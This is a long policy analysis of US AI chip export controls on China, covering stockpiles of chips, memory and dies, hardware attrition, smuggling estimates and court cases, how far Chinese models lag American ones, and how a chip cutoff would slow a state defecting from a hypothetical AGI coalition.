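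Other counts differ mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5%, or a little over a million H100-equivalents. It excludes smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers. CSIS projected 4.6 to 4.8 million accelerators for the end of 2025, but it counted chips rather than computing power, and many of those chips were slow. The H20, for instance, has only 15% of an H100's computing power.

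ChinaTalk also checked its total against an estimate of demand and again reached 2.8 million, but this is weaker support than it seems because it relies on an assumption about the share of chips in use, which comes from conversations and other people's guesses. The workloads ChinaTalk could identify need only about 558,000 H100-equivalents. It reached 2.8 million by assuming that just 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, while the rest are in transit, starting up, idle between training runs or in reserve. A share of 10% would give a total of 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million.

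But if it is even roughly right, a Chinese government in a hurry could free up a lot of computing power by postponing consumer services and bringing idle chips into use. It could then give one laboratory far more compute than any Chinese company has had. CSIS thinks China could already match the largest US clusters of the time, which had 100,000 chips, and perhaps reach 300,000 or 500,000. It expects this approach to fail by around 2030, when a single frontier model may need millions of chips.

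If a country stops adding chips, its share of the world's AI compute also shrinks as other countries add theirs. Epoch AI estimates that the world total tripled in 2025. If that growth continued, the country's share would fall to a third of its former level after one year and a ninth after two. But when the other members have halted their own research, a defector's absolute amount of compute matters more than its share, and a ban does not reduce that amount.

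### How slowly the stock wears out

Most chips would keep working through a breakout of 18 months or two years. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives one of the few detailed failure records. During 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times, and the chips or their memory caused nearly 60% of these interruptions. That is about 250 chip faults, an annual rate of roughly one for every ten chips.

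Many of those chips would have worked again after a restart or repair, so the permanent loss is probably well below 10% a year. Even at 10%, a stock of 1.8 million H100-equivalents would shrink only to 1.6 million after one year and just under 1.5 million after two. Under the square-root rule from Gan's model, the two-year loss would slow research by about 10%, which matters much less than the growth the defector would miss.

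Cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years. This accounting period often reflects when newer chips become a better use of electricity, not when the old ones fail, so a government that could not buy replacements would keep old chips running for longer. ChinaTalk's count still includes Nvidia A100s that Chinese companies bought from 2020 onwards, and does not subtract any that have burned out. The A100s contribute only about 62,000 H100-equivalents, so the resulting overcount is small.

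Spare parts are a harder problem for a defector than chips. A cluster also needs power supplies, cooling equipment, network switches and cables, and one missing component can leave many working processors idle. A defector could take parts from older servers and use any stockpiled chips to replace failed ones. A country with a large electronics industry could make many of the simpler parts itself.

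The effect of losing vendor support is harder to assess. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips and that it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. But ChinaTalk's figures put smuggled chips at about a quarter of the compute inside China, and Chinese buyers keep paying for more. AsiaOne reports that sellers in mainland China were asking over 20 million yuan for each server with Blackwell chips. Buyers who pay that much presumably expect the servers to run for a good while without Nvidia's help. Losing support would disrupt large training clusters more than small ones, because one faulty component can interrupt a job spread over thousands of chips.

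### What China bought before each ban

China has had several chances to buy chips ahead of tighter rules. ChinaTalk estimates that it obtained about 198,000 A100s before October 2022. Chinese buyers next bought about 238,000 of Nvidia's A800s and H800s before Washington banned those too in October 2023. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 ban. Epoch AI estimates that the H20s cost almost $18 billion.

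The middle figure is in serious dispute. ChinaTalk's number comes from Epoch AI's sales data. CSIS's figure of 790,000, from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, is more than three times as high. A small counting error in either figure could not explain the difference.

It is also hard to say how much of this was stockpiling, because companies put most of the chips to work as they arrived, and the totals include chips they would have bought anyway. One way to express the purchases as time is to compare them with what China obtained in the following period. The A100s equalled about five months of A800 and H800 purchases, and the A800s and H800s equalled about ten months of H20 purchases. The H20s equalled about six months of smuggling at Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025. These figures are upper limits on the time gained by buying early.

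Memory is a much clearer case. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites SemiAnalysis's finding that China stockpiled 13 million stacks of HBM, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million stacks in the month between the December 2024 rule's announcement and its start.

The whole stock was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use roughly eight memory stacks each. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) forecast that Huawei would make 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025. At that rate the stock would last two years, and the final month's shipments alone would last 13 months. Yet SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out by the end of 2025, presumably because Huawei had already used some of it and other Chinese chipmakers needed memory too. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research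 firm, cited industry sources who said Huawei had also judged internally that it had enough for a year.

The ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had a delay of about a year, much of it due to stock built up during the month of notice. SemiAnalysis predicted that once this stock ran out, Huawei's output would fall sharply, to about 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026, unless smuggling or Chinese memory production filled the gap. Epoch AI also identifies HBM as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production.

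Huawei obtained its other large stockpile after a ban was in force. American sanctions were supposed to stop TSMC from making advanced dies (the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits) for Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into dies) through another company, Sophgo, and puts the resulting stock at more than 2.9 million dies. *Export Controls and the Future of China's AI Compute Capacity* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) cites a RAND estimate that about 3 million dies gave Huawei the computing power of a million H100s.

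An Ascend 910C contains two dies, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for about 1.45 million chips, or nearly 22 months of production at the 2025 rate. That is close to the 1.6 million that the stockpiled memory could supply. Huawei needs both dies and memory to finish a chip, so neither stockpile would have been much use alone. SemiAnalysis expected the dies to sustain production through 2025 and memory to run short first.

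Factories do not use up chipmaking equipment, and a machine can work for many years if its owner can get parts and service. The Decoder notes that Japan and the Netherlands were slow to adopt the American controls, which gave Chinese companies time to stock up. The estimate that new equipment controls will not reduce chip output until the late 2020s suggests that the machines already in China in 2025 could probably sustain production for at least three years. These machines limit which chips China can make more than how long it can make them.

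| Stockpile | Amount | Supply it gave |
|---|---|---|
| A100s, bought before October 2022 | 62,000 H100-equivalents | Up to 5 months |
| A800s and H800s, bought before October 2023 | 155,000 H100-equivalents | Up to 10 months; more on CSIS's count |
| H20s, bought before April 2025 | 224,000 H100-equivalents | Up to 6 months |
| HBM, bought before the December 2024 rule took effect | 13 million stacks | About 12 months; 24 at the 2025 rate for Ascend alone |
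| TSMC dies, obtained through intermediaries | At least 2.9 million | About 12 to 22 months |
| Chipmaking equipment | No comparable count | Probably 3 years or more |

Companies also try to reserve compute they cannot own. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026) reported on 12 November that Chinese companies were approaching data centres abroad to reserve Nvidia chips, because they feared that a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive would lead to new restrictions. The new American rule came a week later. Reservations are a poor stockpile because a foreign government can cancel them, but the companies' quick reaction shows that buyers need little warning.

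### What limits a defector's stockpile

A defector can time its purchases around the date it chooses to defect, and Samsung's last month of shipments suggests how much even a short grace period would add to its stockpile. A coalition would do better to publish its rules for punishment long before anyone defects, and to make the punishment take effect as soon as someone does.

Money is a fairly weak limit on how many chips a large country can buy. In the Supermicro case, about $2.5 billion bought servers equivalent to some 141,000 H100s. At the same price, a million H100-equivalents would cost about $18 billion, plus buildings and electricity. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Smaller members of a joint project would find it much harder to raise such sums.

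Obsolescence is a stronger limit on stockpiling. An A100 has about 32% of an H100's computing power, and Nvidia's later B200 has about 2.5 times as much as an H100. A chip stored for one generation therefore has 30–40% of the power of a new one. If a country's purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, as world sales of AI compute have done, the most recent year's purchases account for 60% of everything it has ever bought, so stockpiling for years before that adds surprisingly little.

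If such a country doubles its purchases for the whole year before it defects, it ends up with 1.6 times its normal stock. With ordinary purchases it would have had that many chips about six months later, so a year of double buying makes up for only about six months of a ban. It would also need suppliers with that many spare chips, and demand often exceeds supply.

Doubling purchases would be hard to hide from those suppliers. Outsiders eventually found out about China's HBM, the TSMC dies and the chips in Hong Kong, but they learned of the dies only after Huawei had millions of them. CSIS suggests that China could hide large clusters at aluminium smelters or near big hydroelectric dams, where their electricity use would not stand out. Chips in a warehouse use no electricity and might be easier to hide, but the defector would need weeks or months to install them after the ban began.

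## What US chip controls since 2022 did, and how soon

The United States has changed its controls on AI chips every year since October 2022, and under most versions Chinese companies could still legally buy at least one type of Nvidia AI chip. This history is therefore better evidence of how long a government takes to close gaps than of what a complete ban would do.

### The rules and the gaps they left

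The October 2022 rule banned sales to China of chips above certain performance limits, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, slightly modified versions that stayed within the limits. The H800 calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the US Department of Commerce realised its mistake about a month after the rule appeared, but took about 11 more months, until October 2023, to ban the H800.

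The October 2023 update still allowed sales to China of the H20, a chip that has little raw computing power but is good at running trained models. RAND criticises officials for taking months to act on evidence that such chips helped Chinese companies with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The H20 needed no export licence until April 2025.

A leak weakened the December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking equipment. RAND reports that the industry had revealed the planned restrictions in July, so Chinese buyers had about five months to stockpile memory before the official month of notice began.

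In January 2025, the Biden administration tightened the rules for contract chipmakers, after Huawei obtained millions of dies from TSMC through another company. It also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of AI chips to much of the world. President Trump scrapped that rule in May 2025, as Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recounts.

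In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence indefinitely to sell H20 chips to China, according to Geopolitical Monitor. The stop lasted about three months. That summer, Washington agreed to license sales again in exchange for a share of Nvidia's revenue.

| Step | What it stopped | What remained | How long the gap lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | A100s, H100s and advanced chipmaking tools | A800s and H800s | 12 months |
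| October 2023 update | A800s and H800s | H20s | About 18 months |
| December 2024 rule | HBM and more chipmaking equipment | Stockpiled memory; some tools, and servicing of older machines | About 12 months for memory; still open for tools in May 2026 |
| January 2025 rules | Contract manufacturing for disguised Chinese buyers | Dies that Huawei already had | About 12 to 22 months |
| April 2025 licence requirement | H20s | Smuggled and rented chips; licensed H20s from the summer | The stop itself lasted about 3 months |
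| January 2026 rule | Nothing; it eased the ban on H200s | Up to about a million H200s, case by case | About 10 months |
| November 2026 changes | Nvidia's H200 shipments, and much renting of chips abroad | H200s stored in Hong Kong | Still open in December 2026 |

By ChinaTalk's count, the legal substitutes (A800s, H800s and H20s) equalled about 380,000 H100s, or 14% of all the compute Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025. If CSIS's much higher count of A800s and H800s is right, the share was about 23%. Under the square-root rule, losing that compute would have slowed Chinese research by 7–12% in late 2025.

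The legal substitutes mattered more in 2023 and 2024, when China had fewer other chips. The calculation also undervalues the H20, because it counts only raw computing speed and the H20's strength is its memory. Still, smuggled chips, rented chips and Huawei's dies from TSMC now account for much more compute than the legal substitutes do.

### What happened when Washington allowed H200 sales

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20, and the Commerce Department issued the rule on 13 January 2026. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the conditions. Sellers had to certify that the exports would not materially delay American orders, and shipments to China could not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users. The chips also had to pass through a testing laboratory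 in the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff.

IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. One million would provide about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in 2026. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million by January.

Very few of the chips arrived, mainly because Beijing held them back. In some cases, officials reportedly let companies import foreign chips only if they also bought a minimum number of Chinese ones. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received the first significant deliveries in August, seven months after the rule. Each company still had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up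 to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping H200s to China but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation in the previous quarter. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 H200s, far fewer than the 600,000 said to be waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have recorded the other sales in earlier quarters, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high.

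The small number of H200s that China received in 2026 is poor evidence about American controls, because the US government was trying to sell them to China for most of the year. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to speed up approvals.

The episode does show how quickly a supplier can redirect production. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it reportedly stopped to wait for Beijing and switched the capacity to next-generation chips for American customers. IFP calculates that as long as memory is scarce, making an H200 for China means giving up 1.7 times as much computing power in better chips for American customers. A coalition that stopped supplying a defector could probably use much of the freed capacity to make chips for its own members.

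### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to compare when American and Chinese models reached the same level. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Chinese progress seems to have stalled only temporarily, in the second half of 2025. The best Chinese score stayed at about 145 from July to December, while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. By December no Chinese model had passed the score of OpenAI's o3, which came out in April. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), many of them Chinese, have been only four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI.

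The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question, and fits

probability of success = σ(capability − difficulty),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. Models that solve harder tasks get higher capability scores, and CAISI then checks when an American model first had the same score.

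With this method, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026. The tests in DeepSeek's own report, which DeepSeek chose, suggested a gap of about two months. The estimates differ largely because the tasks differ. On one set of competition math problems, V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and developers could not train for the private ones.

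Evaluations of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, disagreed in the same way. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that K3 beat the best public American models in one ranking of front-end coding. By the count in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was far behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On a test with 41 real software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20.

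Other estimates express the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous 12 months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. These percentages are hard to convert into months, and they shrink automatically when both countries' models approach full marks on a test.

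The better-documented estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones mostly fall between four and eight months, with no clear increase since the controls began. A steady lag means Chinese models have improved about as fast as American ones.

### The compute gap and service limits

The difference in compute is much larger, about seven to one by Epoch AI's figures and nine to one by Parrack's. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei's total output of computing power is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

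The controls caused only part of this gap. American companies also have far more money to spend on data centres, so they would probably own more compute than Chinese companies even without the controls. Nobody has a good estimate of how large the gap would have been in that case.

A country with a ninth of its rival's compute can still build a model only months behind, because a frontier model uses a small part of a country's chips. RAND notes that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train such models. A country with less compute can concentrate it on a few flagship projects, but then has less left for other uses. Parrack calculates that if China used half its compute for research, the United States could match that amount and still have 17 times as much as China left for running AI.

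The shortage is easiest to see in services for users. After Zhipu released its GLM-4.7 model in December 2025, demand soon overwhelmed its servers, and the company had to limit new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of the earlier daily number, according to an Asia Society commentary. The commentary also mentions frequent service problems at DeepSeek. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports that DeepSeek restricted access for outside developers after releasing its R1 model in January 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve them.

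DeepSeek imposed its restriction about 15 months after the ban on the H800 and 27 months after the first rule. The restriction is one of the earliest public signs of shortage at a leading Chinese lab. The 15-month delay fits the estimate that chip controls take one to two years to affect AI systems.

But a sudden rush of users caused both shortages, and American companies had the same problem. Microsoft said in January 2026 that demand for its cloud chips exceeded supply. AI Frontiers cites reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might have been idle, partly because state-owned companies bought them for political reasons and ran them badly. Some of China's shortage may therefore come from poor management.

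### Why the model gap is hard to explain

At least four other things affect the lag between Chinese and American models, and some hide the effect of the controls.

- Chinese labs can distil American models. US agencies have accused six companies of this, though Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts see other reasons for the companies' progress too.
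- Better methods reduce the compute a model needs. At $2 an hour, the chip time that DeepSeek reported for training V3 would have cost only about $5.6 million. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen noted that this covered only the final run and left out hundreds of earlier experiments.
- Old chips remain useful long after a ban. V3 ran on H800s, which were legal when DeepSeek could have bought them. According to eyeonchina, in *Where Are They Now*, several sources suggest that DeepSeek also trained V4 partly on H800s. That was about 30 months after their sale became illegal.
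- The American frontier can slow down. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, pauses after safety incidents and a cancelled release cost OpenAI weeks to months in 2026. Such delays shorten the gap even if Chinese labs get no faster.

Copying can hide a great deal of damage, as Gan's model of catch-up shows. Suppose both countries' research proceeds at a constant speed. The follower's lag then settles at

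lag = (1 − s) / δ,

where s is the speed of the follower's own research as a share of the leader's total speed, and δ is again the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Copying supplies whatever progress the follower's own research does not.

If the follower is six months behind and makes 80% of its progress by copying, s is 0.2 and δ is about 13% in this simplified version. Halving the speed of its own research reduces s to 0.1 and increases the lag to only 6.7 months. Under the square-root rule, the follower would have to lose three-quarters of its research compute to slow down that much. If the follower is eight months behind and makes 58% of its progress by copying, the same loss of compute adds about three months.

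So the controls could have seriously damaged Chinese research without changing the measured lag by much. But the lag would also have changed little if the controls had barely affected research, so the same formula can't show that they did serious damage.

### The case that the controls work

Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have excellent researchers but too little compute, and that they have stayed close only by exploiting loopholes and distilling American models. If the United States and its allies stopped both, Anthropic thinks they might secure a lead of 12–24 months.

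The best support for the view that the controls hold back Chinese AI companies comes from Chinese executives, who have little reason to flatter American policy. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of receiving restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, who may hope to influence American policy.

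The controls have also had less time to work than their 2022 start date suggests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* argues that they took full effect only in October 2023, and that they are meant to limit China's total compute, not to stop any single project. On this view, the success of a few Chinese models is weak evidence of whether the policy works. The effects should grow as clusters get larger. RAND estimated in 2025 that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, along with much more electricity and harder engineering.

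Better algorithms don't remove this handicap. If both countries learn a method that doubles what each chip can do, the country with nine times the chips still has nine times the effective compute. And as AI does more of the research, the country with fewer chips can also run fewer AI researchers.

Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would benefit commercially from stricter controls. Its claim about a longer lead is a forecast that can't be tested against past results, because the controls have always had the loopholes.

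### The case that they failed

The opposing argument is that the controls were supposed to keep China well behind in AI, yet after four years its best models are only months behind. AI Frontiers reviewed the evidence in July 2025 and concluded that controls on chipmaking tools had significantly slowed China's chip industry, but that controls on chips had not seriously slowed the improvement of China's AI models.

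Chatham House attributes the controls' shortcomings to their focus on hardware. Developers can now gain a lot from more efficient algorithms and better ways of running models, and a chip shortage gives them a strong reason to pursue both. Chatham House also considers leaks unavoidable, because rising demand makes smuggling more profitable. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) goes further and suggests that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress.

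The controls may also destroy the US leverage they rely on. Geopolitical Monitor argues that a supplier whose rules change every few months is too unreliable to build on, which gives Chinese companies good reason to switch to domestic chips even when American ones are available. Before V4's release, DeepSeek worked with Huawei so that the model would run well on Chinese processors. As head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang argued for years that giving up the Chinese market harms the United States, though the company had billions of dollars of sales at stake.

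Beijing left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which suggests that it did not regard its shortage of American chips as an emergency. This is perhaps the most awkward fact for supporters of the controls. A government that believed the shortage was about to make it lose the AI race would hardly have left the chips there, though it might have accepted a short-term loss to build up its own industry. Chinese companies plainly wanted the chips.

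The claim that controls caused China's push for self-sufficiency is weaker. According to the Asia Society commentary, China has pursued self-sufficiency in semiconductors since 2014, eight years before the first AI chip ban. The controls probably had the smaller effect of making private companies more willing to take part.

Critics and supporters of the controls are partly judging different things. The evidence supports the critics on the quality of China's best models so far, and the supporters on how much compute China has and how many people its labs can serve. A defector would care about both, but in a short breakout it would care most about a single AGI project.

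### What a complete and sudden cutoff would do

No country has ever lost all its foreign AI chips at once. If supporters of the controls are right, a complete cutoff would close the gaps in the American rules and so do far more than those rules did. The effect would still take time to appear in models.

Suppose China's lag had to grow from seven months to 18, the middle of Anthropic's range. That would take 11 months if Chinese models stopped improving altogether, and 22 months if they kept improving at half the American pace. Under the square-root rule, halving their compute would slow them to 71% of the American pace, and the lag would take a little over three years to grow that much. So even on the favourable view, the full effect might come too late to stop an 18-month breakout.

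If the critics are right, a cutoff would first hurt ordinary users and smaller labs, while the government gave its best chips to one project. Researchers would find ways to use less compute, and domestic factories would eventually replace some of the lost supply. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* takes a middle position, that controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. New chip factories take years to build, so the critics' point about self-sufficiency matters much more for a long breakout than for a short one.

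Chinese labs have also been able to copy American labs that kept advancing. A defector whose rivals had stopped advancing would soon have little left to copy, so the small changes in China's lag since 2022 probably understate how much a chip cutoff would slow a defector.

The closest thing to a sudden cutoff came in November 2026, when a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot relies heavily on such chips and expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses them entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress half as fast as before and fall another six months behind within a year.

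*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), citing a Reuters story, reports that Zhipu may also release its next model, GLM-5.5, in the first quarter of 2027 or later instead of by the end of 2026. The new rule cannot explain the whole delay, because Zhipu had originally planned a November release and was already behind schedule. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes American companies cracking down on distillation in the same month, so even this case mixes two causes.

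These forecasts came from unnamed sources within days of the rule, but they suggest that a cutoff can disrupt a company's next model if the company rents its chips instead of owning them.

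## Smuggled chips and rented compute abroad

A country that can no longer buy foreign AI chips can still smuggle them in, or rent chips that stay abroad. By ChinaTalk's count, smuggled and rented chips together supplied just over half of the compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. In a sudden cutoff, foreign governments could end the rentals but could not take back the smuggled chips.

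### How many chips smugglers bring in

Smuggling began on a small scale. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. Chinese companies could still legally buy the H800 then, so they had little reason to pay smugglers. Allen told Congress that large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024, within months of the ban on the H800. By mid-2024, journalists had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of a completed deal worth more than $100 million.

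CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Some of its evidence was 132 offers of controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Offers of whole servers averaged about 1,200 chips and offers of separate cards about 400, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate what they have, and several may advertise the same shipment.

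Epoch AI used two calculations to reach its estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. One starts with the chips that court documents and press investigations describe as diverted or missing outside China, which are equal to nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some accusations may be false and some shipments may never have arrived. It then scales the result up, guessing that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling, and gets roughly 530,000.

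The other calculation starts with the black market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each handles in a year (about 200 to 12,000), and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own deliveries. That gives about 700,000. Epoch AI's final figure blends the two estimates.

The yearly estimates are below, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Year and estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
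|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |

The central figures are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from CNAS's 2024 figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's model of the black market. The estimates of computing power differ more than the chip counts because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were the newest ones.

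Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of smuggling accusations. The Supermicro prosecution accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, accounts for 111,000. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other roughly 50,000, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them reached China.

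Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Malaysia is only one route, so a total of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents across all routes seems plausible, though some of the servers from Malaysia may have held no restricted chips.

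Reviews of individual documents have found far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, which would buy fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents at the Supermicro price. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume.

According to Epoch AI, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, but their total computing power tripled because smugglers switched to newer chips. A smuggling route that carries the same number of chips each month therefore delivers more compute with every new generation.

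### Smuggling in the courts and in Congress

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reviews five American prosecutions with 14 defendants. In several, prosecutors describe a similar pattern. A company that looks like an ordinary customer buys the equipment, though in one case the buyer was a property firm that had never completed a property deal. The goods go first to Southeast Asia, with paperwork that looks valid when they leave the United States. Somebody then relabels or repacks them and sends them on to China.

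The property firm's case involves 400 A100s, equal to about 126 H100s in computing power, while the Supermicro case involves over a thousand times as much. According to the Supermicro indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone. Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at an inspection that August, but prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw dummy machines and the real ones were already gone. A Taiwanese broker has pleaded guilty to four counts, and a Supermicro co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

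The charges were public by late April 2026, about a year after the spring 2025 shipments. The co-founder is due in court in May 2027, and the broker is due to be sentenced that September, more than two years after the shipments. A defector that took 18 months to reach AGI would finish while the courts were still hearing such a case. But officials can act earlier than prosecutors. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public.

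Nvidia had claimed there was no evidence of chip diversion, but on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time Huang had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls.

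Huang also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, although Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that the Justice Department is also investigating. The reported testimony doesn't quantify the smuggling, so it doesn't help us choose between the estimates. It may matter more for enforcement, because Nvidia now has less excuse for not checking where its customers' servers are.

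The US government was slow to deal with the transit countries. In March 2025 it was asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025), but it didn't require licences until 20 months later. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the November rule, lists five countries where sales now need a licence because of the risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered in the United States, though the exporter has to report the sale.

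Licences let officials refuse a suspicious order before it ships. In one of the prosecutions, the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore. Exports to those countries needed no licence at the time, so nobody had to approve the sale. The new list of five countries still leaves some routes open, since it omits India, which appears in C4ADS's shipping data.

### Whether a defector could smuggle more

A defector would have a strong motive to expand smuggling quickly. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would raise the cost of a million H100-equivalents from about $18 billion to $27–35 billion. A large state could still pay that. During the three-month ban on the H20 in 2025, Chinese buyers obtained over $1 billion of smuggled chips, according to Financial Times reporting that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as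 much raw computing power per month as legal H20 sales had provided. Some of the smuggling would have happened without the ban.

The supply of smuggled chips is harder to expand than the demand for them. Smugglers divert chips from legal trade with other countries, and that trade has to be large enough to hide what they take. American controls left most of Southeast Asia free to buy chips. A coalition could ration chips to every country it did not trust, and the suppliers' halt of server shipments to the region in November 2026 suggests that this could take effect within weeks. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was only about 3% of the world's compute. At that rate, a defector used to buying a tenth of the world's chips would replace less than a third of its supply.

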